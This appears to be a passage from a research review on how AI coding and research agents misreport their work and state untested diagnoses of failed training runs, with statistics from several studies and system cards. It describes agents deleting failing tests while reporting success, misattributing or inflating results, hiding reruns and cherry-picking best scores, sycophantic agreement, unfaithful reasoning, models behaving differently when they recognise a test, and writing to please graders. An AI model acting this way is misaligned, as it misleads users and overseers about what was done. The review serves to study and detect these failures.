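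In one SWE-chat session, an agent updating a set of automated tests could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that the tests had been converted and added a green check mark. The user needed to know about the failed attempt because the deletion left the software with one fewer test.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also used SWE-chat and found a much higher figure in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared the claims in 435 work reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, with the agent's records. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

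Yang and colleagues' data imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful, though they don't report a rate per claim. They tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published scores are possible only if about 480 of those claims were unfaithful. If unfaithful claims were spread evenly over reports of equal length, about 73% of reports would contain at least one. The actual figure is half that, so the unfaithful claims are concentrated in a minority of reports, partly because long reports contain more claims. Still, a researcher who finds one unsupported statement in a diagnosis has good reason to check the others.

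Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 25 (7%) presented a cause as established when the evidence had not isolated it. These are the closest to a bad diagnosis, and they are probably underrepresented in this sample. Users notice when a supposedly fixed program still fails, but they may never find out that the stated reason for a failure was only a guess.

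One of the 25 concerned an application that played no sound. A subagent suggested that one component of the audio software might not be receiving any sound. In the final report, the agent asserted that this component caused the silence by producing a stream without audio data. It then wrote a replacement that compiled, but compiling didn't test whether the component was at fault. Later the agent got the sound working by bypassing a whole chain of components, but the fault could have been anywhere in that chain.

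Two other mistakes could easily happen on a cluster. In one case, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the summary line of its output, which gave the number of files checked and showed that no automatic fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean," but the checker prints the same kind of summary when it finds errors, and a later check found one. In the other case, an agent reported that its fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had passed for the previous version of the software. Similarly, an assistant could wrongly confirm a fix to a training run by looking at a job that started before the fix.

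### Why the rates differ so much

The shares in these studies run from 0.1% to more than half.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selena Zhang, Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of sessions |
| Selena Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Anthropic | Work reported as done or verified when it was not | 1.8% of uses |
| Anthropic | Unverified guess stated as fact | 4.6% of uses |
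| Yang and colleagues, SWE-chat | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | 37% of reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete review with a false claim or an undisclosed gap | 55% of runs |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies counted. The 1.8% and 37% figures both come from SWE-chat, so differences between developers or tasks can't explain most of the twentyfold gap between them. Transluce counted only severe cases and designed its judge to avoid false alarms. Yang and colleagues counted every unsupported claim, including one that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more.

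Misreporting rates also vary by setting, so a company can't assume that a published rate applies to its own engineers. When Transluce applied the same judge and definition to SWE-chat and to its own staff's sessions, the rates differed by a factor of about 18. The two groups used different models for different work, and Selena Zhang warns that the data can't support comparisons between models.

OverclaimBench has the highest rate because its tasks leave agents with unfinished work to disclose. The 80% figure excludes runs in which the agent had touched every file and could truthfully report a complete review. Many everyday coding tasks are short, so the agent finishes them and has no unfinished work to disclose. Diagnosis is more like OverclaimBench because nearly every investigation leaves some possible causes untested.

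Users also notice only some of the false claims. Tang and colleagues looked for complaints and corrections from developers and found 1,221 instances of inaccurate self-reporting, from which Yang and colleagues later drew their cases. According to Smyth and colleagues, the search covered 20,574 sessions, or about six instances per 100 sessions. If more than a third of reports contain an unfaithful claim, most such claims go unchallenged. Some are too trivial to mention, and others probably go unnoticed because the developer trusted the report.

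Some newer models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post based on a few days' work, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If models also report their work more honestly when they suspect a test, benchmarks will underestimate how often models mislead people in ordinary use.

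Fable 5.2 at first seemed to cheat very little on a larger set of tasks. An automatic grader had flagged a few attempts, but the model's descriptions of them sounded so reasonable that peralice thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in these descriptions differed slightly from those in the model's code, and that the difference changed what the solutions did.

### Research agents that write up their own experiments

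Investigating a failed training run is a small research project in which the assistant forms hypotheses, designs experiments and reports results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested how honestly agents do such research when nobody yet knows the answer. Ten scientists, most with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine agents attempted each study and submitted a paper with their code and logs.

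For each task, the agents received a list of integrity requirements in advance. For example, every number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to let them review and improve their work. A judge based on GPT-6 Astra then checked each submission four times.

Of the 135 submissions, 114 (84%) failed at least one integrity requirement. The paper did not match the code in 90 of them, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not completed in 68. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, failed every time.

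The standard was strict, since a single violation failed a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the individual requirements, but only about a quarter of its papers met all of them. Strictness doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the six weakest agents still had no passing papers when Lee and colleagues passed every paper that met at least 90% of its requirements.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) also regraded 30 of the submissions using a model from a different company and different software around it. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so most papers probably do have integrity problems. But it passed twice as many papers, so the exact figure of 84% depends on the choice of judge.

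Lee and colleagues also read the transcripts of 64 submissions to see how the problems arose. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. That program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

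An assistant could make the same error when it reports which causes it has ruled out. If it lists the causes it tested by looking only at the jobs it launched, the list will look complete even when it forgot to launch one. It would have to compare the list with its original plan to notice the omission.

The benchmark also required agents to submit supporting files. Depending on the task, these could include a plan written before the experiments, a log for each run or a record of what the agent had attempted. Despite this requirement, the judge found the files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. That total covers several kinds of file, so it doesn't show how many agents failed to record their unsuccessful attempts.

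### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agents' files by hand for the sources of 256 numbers in 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but they came from a different experiment, measurement or run than the one the paper described. Only a minority had no source at all, although some commentators took the integrity failures as proof that agents make up data. The judge in *Into the Unknown* also found few signs of outright cheating, flagging only two of the 135 submissions for results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

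In a diagnosis, a misattributed number can be harder to catch than an invented one. Suppose an assistant reports that the loss fell to 2.1 after it lowered the learning rate, but the 2.1 comes from an earlier run with the old setting. A researcher who searches the logs for 2.1 will find it and may consider the claim confirmed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that checking whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files would accept 87 to 95% of misattributed numbers.

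These errors may well be honest mistakes. An agent that has run dozens of similar experiments can easily copy a figure from the wrong file, as people do. Either way, the report misleads the researcher by attributing a result to a change that didn't produce it. Naming the run next to each number, as in "2.1 in job 418, which used the lower learning rate", would make most such errors easy to find.

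### Reruns that the write-up left out

The clearest evidence on failed experiments comes from a machine learning task. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. The group wanted to know whether the models could match a recent human invention that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours.

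GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had reported better results than these. When their ideas did not work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that its only reason for repeating the runs was to get a better checkpoint. In its write-up, it referred to the repeats briefly and for just part of the measurements, while Sol left them out of its own write-up altogether.

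Reporting only the best run can make a useless method look effective. Suppose a method has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve across runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The average of ten runs will be close to the true value, but the best of the ten will exceed it by about 1.5 points on average. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell this method from one that really adds 1.5 points, but could if the write-up listed all ten scores.

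The same goes for an assistant that restarts a spiking run many times and reports only the attempt that got through.

The models' write-ups described their methods in detail but left out that the methods barely helped or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye do not consider the write-ups directly untrue. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method partly on the human invention, which it had probably learned about during training, and did not mention that invention. A check for false statements would miss all of this, but it would count as lying by omission under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

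### When agents report that they failed

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better in one of the *Into the Unknown* tasks. Its new method beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data but lost when trained on all of it. Sol tried many times to improve the method, but it still needed too much data and did worse on all three other materials Sol tried. Sol acknowledged these failures and wrote its paper around them.

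Lee and colleagues count this as a fault because Sol stopped working on the method instead of trying another approach. They found similar behavior in 34 of the 64 transcripts, in which agents recognized that they had missed a requirement, then either documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. That is a reasonable complaint for a benchmark of research ability. In a diagnosis, though, an assistant that stops early does much less harm if it says so than if it names a cause.

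The same model therefore hid failed attempts in one study and disclosed them in another. The instructions may have made a difference, since *Into the Unknown* told agents in advance that they would have to account for their work. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and the agents in OverclaimBench didn't disclose gaps even though the prompt included a question about the scope of the review. A researcher should ask for a list of failed attempts, because asking takes little effort, but can't rely on the list being complete.

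In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who had written those papers, and so already knew the problems well, graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

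Six days of experiments without an answer are mostly dead ends, and people who have studied the same question can judge which ones are worth knowing about. A rejection doesn't show whether the agents reported those dead ends honestly, because an honest account wouldn't have answered the research question either. A researcher diagnosing a failed training run could still use such an account to decide what to try next.

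## Why do assistants state explanations they have not tested?

An assistant can usually find an explanation for a failed run faster than it can test one. The researcher or the first error message may suggest an explanation, and the assistant's training data included many accounts of similar failures. The assistant may skip the test because it goes along with the researcher, settles on the first explanation it finds, or was rewarded for guessing in training. It may also give reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer. These causes can act together, and most of the evidence for them comes from exam questions, coding and cloud systems rather than failed training runs.

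### Agreeing with the researcher

If a researcher shares a loss curve and adds, "I think it's the learning rate," a sycophantic assistant will tend to agree, whatever the logs contain.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, measured the tendency of five assistants to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

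Sharma and colleagues traced part of this behavior to the way developers train assistants. People choose the better of two replies, and the model learns to write replies that people would choose. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's stated views.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. According to Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) in *Invisible Saboteurs*, OpenAI blamed a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. But OpenAI had made other changes in the same update, so its explanation is plausible but not verified.

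Bo and colleagues also ran an experiment with a task similar to diagnosing a training run. They asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to debug two small models, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. Each training script contained four planted faults, such as unshuffled data or input values on very different scales. Each student worked on one script with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them.

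The students' models improved significantly only with the correcting chatbot. With the agreeable one, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% with the correcting one. Yet 71% of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average they rated them equally helpful and reliable. Because the researchers built one chatbot to agree, the experiment measures the harm sycophancy can do, not how often ordinary assistants are sycophantic. An experienced engineer would also have fewer misconceptions for a chatbot to endorse.

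Sycophancy harms even expert researchers, because agreement from a sycophantic assistant is weak evidence. Suppose a researcher is 50% sure that the learning rate caused a failure. If an assistant agrees 80% of the time when the researcher is right and 20% of the time when the researcher is wrong, its agreement should raise that confidence to 80%. A sycophantic assistant might agree 95% of the time when the researcher is right and 70% of the time when the researcher is wrong, so its agreement should raise the confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. A researcher who mistakes the second assistant for the first will restart the run 80% confident in a diagnosis that warrants only about 58%.

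Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes three newer tests of this kind. In one, a user poses a difficult science or mathematics problem and proposes a wrong answer, either neutrally or while pressing the model to accept it. Anthropic measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. Mythos 5 did about as well as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview with both kinds of prompt, and both models did better than the Claude Opus models in the comparison.

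A related test checks whether a model rejects a false factual premise both when the user asks about it directly ("Does X exist?") and when the user takes it for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). Claude Opus 4.8 did best, followed by Mythos 5. Researchers often take a cause for granted in the same way when they ask about a failed run. For example, asking "Why did the learning rate break this run?" instead of "Why did this run break?" leaves the assistant less room to disagree about the cause.

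The third test uses a command-line tool that the model did not encounter in training. The user quotes a subtly wrong command from a teammate, and the model should check it against the tool's documentation. Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, which tended to read the documentation first. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command as given and then correct itself. On a cluster, the command could cancel someone's job before the model corrected it.

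Claude Opus 5, released about six weeks later, got a nearly perfect score on a version of this test, according to its system card. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure from a user or developer, Anthropic found that Opus 5 did so slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, though less often than the other Claude models in the comparison.

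Some models agree with claims they have recognized as false. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) cites evidence of this and presents a benchmark for the damage it can do. In the benchmark, an agent completes a task correctly and then receives a message that wrongly accuses it of a mistake. The benchmark measures whether the agent leaves the correct work alone. In a diagnosis, the accusation might be "You misread the log." A good assistant would reread the log before defending or abandoning its diagnosis.

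Early users of Opus 5 complained that the model confidently made unsupported claims and then dramatically took them back. A retraction may mean that the claim was wrong, but a sycophantic assistant would also retract a correct one, so the researcher has to ask what new evidence changed the diagnosis.

Sycophancy can also affect an assistant when the researcher has proposed no cause. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studies coding agents that keep editing code when no change is needed. If a researcher asks an assistant to fix the bug in a training script but the fault is a broken GPU, an over-compliant assistant may change the script anyway and then explain why the change was necessary.

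### Settling on the first idea

An assistant can also settle on a wrong cause even when there is nobody to please. Psychologists call this anchoring in people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that an arbitrary starting number pulls people's later estimates toward it. In a diagnosis, the anchor might be the first error in the log, a colleague's note or the assistant's own first guess.

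*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measured how including a wrong label in the prompt affected GPT-4.1's classification of 219 examples. The model classified 76.3% of them correctly without the label and 68.5% with it. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 examples it had originally classified correctly.

Asking the model to reason step by step did not clearly help, since accuracy still fell by 5.5 percentage points. With a warning in the prompt, accuracy did not fall measurably, although the margin of error allows for a drop of about five points. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note could plausibly have a similar effect on an assistant that takes over the investigation, although GPT-4.1 is an old model and choosing a category is much simpler than diagnosing a run.

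A model's confidence in its own answer also seems to affect how much a suggestion sways it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are right. If this also holds for diagnosis, a researcher's suggestion will have the most influence when the logs are ambiguous, which is also when the researcher most needs an independent opinion.

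Riddell and colleagues list premature fixation on one hypothesis as a type of reasoning error in their study of cloud failures. They also found that giving models more data could make their diagnoses worse. When they withheld alerts from traces, which record how requests pass from one program to another, the share of fully correct diagnoses usually rose, by up to about seven percentage points. The models had often concentrated on which program called which and ignored other connections, such as which programs ran on the same server. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy, so fixation may explain only part of the effect. The study used fairly small open models, but a large training run produces even more noise.

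In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues classified episodes from ordinary coding work in which developers objected to what an agent had done. About 12% involved a wrong diagnosis of the project. In 41% of those, the main cause was that the agent had settled too quickly on a plausible interpretation and proceeded as if it had confirmed it. The researchers inferred these causes from session logs and could not determine a cause for about a quarter of all episodes. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent added code and asserted that it "ensures tables exist" before other programs looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

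People can also anchor on the assistant's guesses. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) observed programmers who used language models for debugging, and reports that the model's wrong early hypotheses were the main cause of frustration. It also warns against framing a problem too strongly, as in "the bug must be in the contract" (the formal statement of what a piece of code should do). If the researcher adopts the assistant's first guess and repeats it in the next message, the assistant may treat it as the researcher's own view and agree, and both may end up confident in a cause that neither has tested.

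To avoid accepting untested explanations, the troubleshooting agent in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) treats a user's explanation as one more candidate cause, not as evidence for it. In the paper's running example, a water pump sometimes fails to start but works normally once it is running. A user might blame the pressure switch, but a worn capacitor in the motor's starting circuit would explain the same symptom. The agent therefore asks whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum means the motor is receiving power, which counts against the switch, though a mechanical blockage could cause the hum as well as a worn capacitor. When a user says "I think it's the learning rate" about a failed training run, an assistant should likewise ask a question whose answer would help distinguish that cause from others.

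### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A model's stated reasons can be false even when they sound sensible. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing worked examples in which the right answer was always A. They then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that supported it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

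Newer models reason at length before they answer, but that reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by asking each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models had not omitted it to save space.

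An assistant could likewise repeat a researcher's suspicion without saying where it came from. For example, if the researcher mentions the learning rate, the assistant may name it as the cause but cite only the shape of the loss curve in its explanation. The researcher may then take the diagnosis as independent support for their own idea.

An assistant can be right about why a training run failed and wrong about how it reached that conclusion, or the reverse. Suppose a corrupted data file caused a run to fail. The researcher had wondered aloud about the data, and the assistant blames the file, citing invalid values in the log. If those values are there, the assistant has described the run correctly, even if it chose that answer because of the researcher's remark. If it instead blames the learning rate and accurately describes how it reached that conclusion, it is still wrong about the run.

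The researcher can check the assistant's explanation of the run against the logs or with a rerun. The assistant's explanation of its own reasoning is harder to check, because nothing on the cluster records why the model gave its answer. Turpin and Chen had to change the prompt and see whether the answer changed. A researcher could similarly give the same logs to a fresh session without suggesting a cause. If the new session also identifies the learning rate as the cause, the researcher's remark probably didn't determine the first answer. But both sessions use the same model and may make the same mistake, so only a test of the run can verify the cause.

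### Mechanisms that the data contradict

Research agents can also defend an explanation that their own data contradict. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass, and the agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish the two kinds of particle.

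One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons because a muon travels in a straight line, and one short stretch of its path sends light directly at the detector, producing a sharp initial peak.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the open question, three of its five attempts ended with the wrong mechanism. The agents realized that early light mattered, but they counted the photons in the first 20 to 25% of each event's total duration instead of in a fixed time window. At a distance of 10 meters, the share of photons in that early period was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial flash.

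The three agents had actually measured a side effect of the number of photons. A typical electron event registered about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. Those late photons stretched the total duration, so most of the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 meters, where both kinds of event registered only about four photons, the difference disappeared. None of the agents tried a fixed one-nanosecond window at 10 meters, which would have given 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons from the same data, the opposite of what their explanation predicted.

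In another version of the task, Eulig planted a false claim in the background material, namely that electrons would have the larger share of early light. All five agents tested the claim and rejected it. One agent then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it with claims that its own results contradicted. For example, it said that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its table gave 6.73.

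Sycophancy can't easily explain that last case, because the agent had just used evidence to contradict its instructions. It checked someone else's claim more carefully than its own. An assistant might likewise correctly reject the researcher's theory about the learning rate, then blame the network for slow steps even though its own table lists equally slow steps in jobs that ran on a single server.

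Eulig distinguishes this failure from unfaithful reasoning. The agents may have described exactly how they reached their conclusions, even though the physics was wrong. But Eulig judged the agents by their final reports and did not test whether they had reasoned the way they said they did.

Better instructions helped only some models. In five more attempts, Opus 4.6 followed a procedure that fixed the distances and told it to challenge its conclusions, and it never defended a wrong mechanism. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each defended a wrong mechanism in one attempt. Eulig found this failure in 7 of 28 attempts overall. The count comes from one simulation with older models, and a single person classified the results afterward. Eulig presents it as evidence that the failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

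### When guessing earns a better score

Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because of how developers train and grade them. A model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a birthday appeared only once in the training text, the model may not have retained it, but it can still produce a plausible date because it has learned what birthdays look like.

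Before an assistant opens the logs, it can only offer what usually causes such crashes, because the text it was trained on doesn't include the cause of that particular crash. It has learned to write this in the same confident style as an engineer's finished report.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave even partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

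In an invented example, two assistants diagnose 100 failures. Both know the cause of 60. For the other 40, one assistant admits that it doesn't know, while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score for correct answers only | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that admits gaps | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Assistant that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

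The usual score has no penalty for wrong answers, so the assistant that guesses scores higher even though it sends researchers after 30 wrong causes. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is above one half. Anthropic reports this net score in its tests of factual knowledge to avoid rewarding guesses that are probably wrong.

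Those tests also suggest that answering correctly and admitting uncertainty are separate skills. Claude Opus 4.8 improved its net score mainly by declining to answer when it was unsure, while Mythos 5 did so by getting more answers right. On one test, Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but also gave more wrong answers, because it declined less often.

Diagnosis benchmarks can create the same incentive. Cloud-OpsBench required answers to name a component and a fault type, with no option to leave the case open. *Your Wish Is My Commit* similarly argues that coding benchmarks mainly reward agents for resolving a problem and give no credit for leaving sound code alone. A developer who trains a model on such tasks, or picks the version that scores best on them, will tend to get an assistant that always names a cause.

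Kalai's argument explains why models guess, but not how much of the overclaiming in real reports comes from this incentive. It also doesn't fully explain why an assistant would claim to have checked a guess. Writing "I verified this with a rerun" can earn extra reward only if the grader reads the report rather than just the final answer.

### Writing for the grader

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, including how it presents that work. Anthropic found signs that a version of Mythos 5 had learned to write for such graders. It used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at a given token into a short English description. For each coding transcript, Anthropic applied the autoencoder to 50 randomly chosen tokens and had another model judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader.

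In certain coding tasks, mainly those that Anthropic had already considered vulnerable to exploitation, many of the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to grading. Usually the model seemed only to register that someone would grade its work, but sometimes the descriptions suggested that it was considering how to satisfy the grader. Both patterns became more common during training, and the model almost never mentioned them in its visible text. Because the tool can produce false descriptions, Anthropic compared the results with a second measurement of the model's internal activity, which broadly agreed.

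The researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with graders and had the model repeat the tasks. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. It also received a lower reward for its behavior, which suggests that the graders had encouraged these habits.

Graders may have taught the model to sound careful about small matters. An assistant with this habit might flag its choice of a variable name as a judgment call and still state an untested cause as fact. The caveat about the name is not evidence that the assistant would also have mentioned more serious doubts.

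Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial. Suppressing the activity mainly changed how the model presented its solutions, not the solutions themselves, and the activity was much weaker in transcripts of the company's own everyday use. Making the training prompts look more like real requests made the habits less common but reduced awareness of graders only modestly, so something else must also contribute. The researchers also studied a somewhat different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. The experiment is good evidence that grading shapes how a model describes its work, but it did not test whether grading causes false claims of having checked something.

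One training transcript comes closer to that. A coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and used it to choose a matching name. The task did not prohibit this, but the agent did not mention it in its final report. The tool's description of the model's internal activity referred to making the choice look like good engineering practice. This is only one case, and Anthropic's monitoring had flagged it as suspicious.

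### Does the model know that it is unsure?

Asking an assistant to state its doubts helps only if the model can tell when it is unsure. Early evidence suggested that models often can. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before it was trained as an assistant, but less closely afterward.

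The system card for Opus 5 offers more direct evidence. Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of the model's training. Claude Opus 4.8 summarized the transcripts and looked for recurring or unusual behavior. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the notable claims. The transcripts include the model's private reasoning, which a user might never see, so the reviewers could compare that reasoning with the model's answer.

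The clearest problem found was that Opus 5 sometimes gave confident answers that its reasoning did not support. In one case, the model had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. Its private reasoning did not analyze the folds. It couldn't see the pattern clearly, so it chose B, which it recalled as the typical answer to this kind of puzzle. In its reply, it said that only one option kept the diagonal lines in the right positions, as if it had worked this out.

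In another case, the model had written a program and was supposed to check it against a sample. It wrote in its private reasoning, "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust," and then submitted the program without running it. An assistant that treated a proposed fix for a training run this way would have no test result to report, only its confidence in the fix.

A third example comes from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use. The model calculated a company's working capital as $3,300, which was not among the possible answers, so it guessed which answer the grader expected and chose $3,600. It also decided to leave out a figure because readers could have used it to see that the calculation didn't lead to that answer. The reply presented $3,600 as the result of the subtraction. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

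The training review doesn't give a rate for confident guesses, though Anthropic describes the number of cases as surprising. Most of the cases involved mathematics. The method also relies on private reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found that such reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. In the cube puzzle, the model might have done some analysis without writing it down. But in the only reasoning on record, the model treats its answer as a guess, so it should at least have told the user that it was guessing.

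Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity that did not appear in its text. It applied the autoencoder to transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5. When the model invented facts, the autoencoder's descriptions of its internal activity often labeled the content as fabricated. These descriptions can be wrong, and the flagged transcripts are not typical. If the descriptions are right, the model sometimes had the information it needed to warn the user, even when its text contained no sign of doubt.

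In such cases, developers could try to train the assistant to report its doubt. That won't work when the model is confidently wrong, as Owusu and Feldman found models can be. If an assistant is wrongly certain that the learning rate caused a failure, it has no doubt to report, and the researcher will discover the mistake only by testing the run.

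## How can an assistant be trained to report its uncertainty?

In reinforcement learning, a score that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. Developers have therefore tried scoring other things too, such as the model's stated confidence and its account of its own failures.

### Scoring a stated confidence

To reward honest confidence, a developer needs a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better.

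Suppose an assistant blames an unstable optimizer for a loss spike, and such diagnoses are right 71% of the time. If it claims 95% confidence, its squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 when it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 when it is wrong. The average is 0.71 × 0.0025 + 0.29 × 0.9025, or about 0.264. If it claims 71%, the average is 0.71 × 0.29² + 0.29 × 0.71², or about 0.206.

More generally, if a claim is right with probability p and the assistant states a confidence of q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so understating confidence also worsens the score. An assistant that always said 50% to be safe would average 0.25.

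On any single correct diagnosis, exaggerated confidence still receives a smaller penalty than honest confidence (0.0025 against 0.0841). Honest reporting gets the lower penalty only on average, so the developer needs many cases with known answers.

If the Brier score is the only reward, an assistant can get a perfect score by giving a diagnosis it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. In the example, claiming 95% then scores about 0.446 on average, claiming 71% scores about 0.504, and giving a deliberately wrong diagnosis with 0% confidence scores zero.

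If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by naming the most likely cause and stating its true probability.

Some other proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a cause has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports that honestly, the penalty averages 0.69 and the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by naming a cause it knows is wrong and reporting a 0% chance that it is right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule avoids this problem as long as correctness gets enough weight.

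### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They supplied both paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. They added irrelevant paragraphs to bring the total to eight for every question. The model therefore often had to answer without the evidence it needed, much like an assistant that can't determine the cause of a failure from the logs.

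The table compares the model before training, after ordinary training for correctness, and after training with the new reward. A calibration error of 0.03 is a gap of three percentage points. The other tasks are six sets of questions that the model was not trained on.

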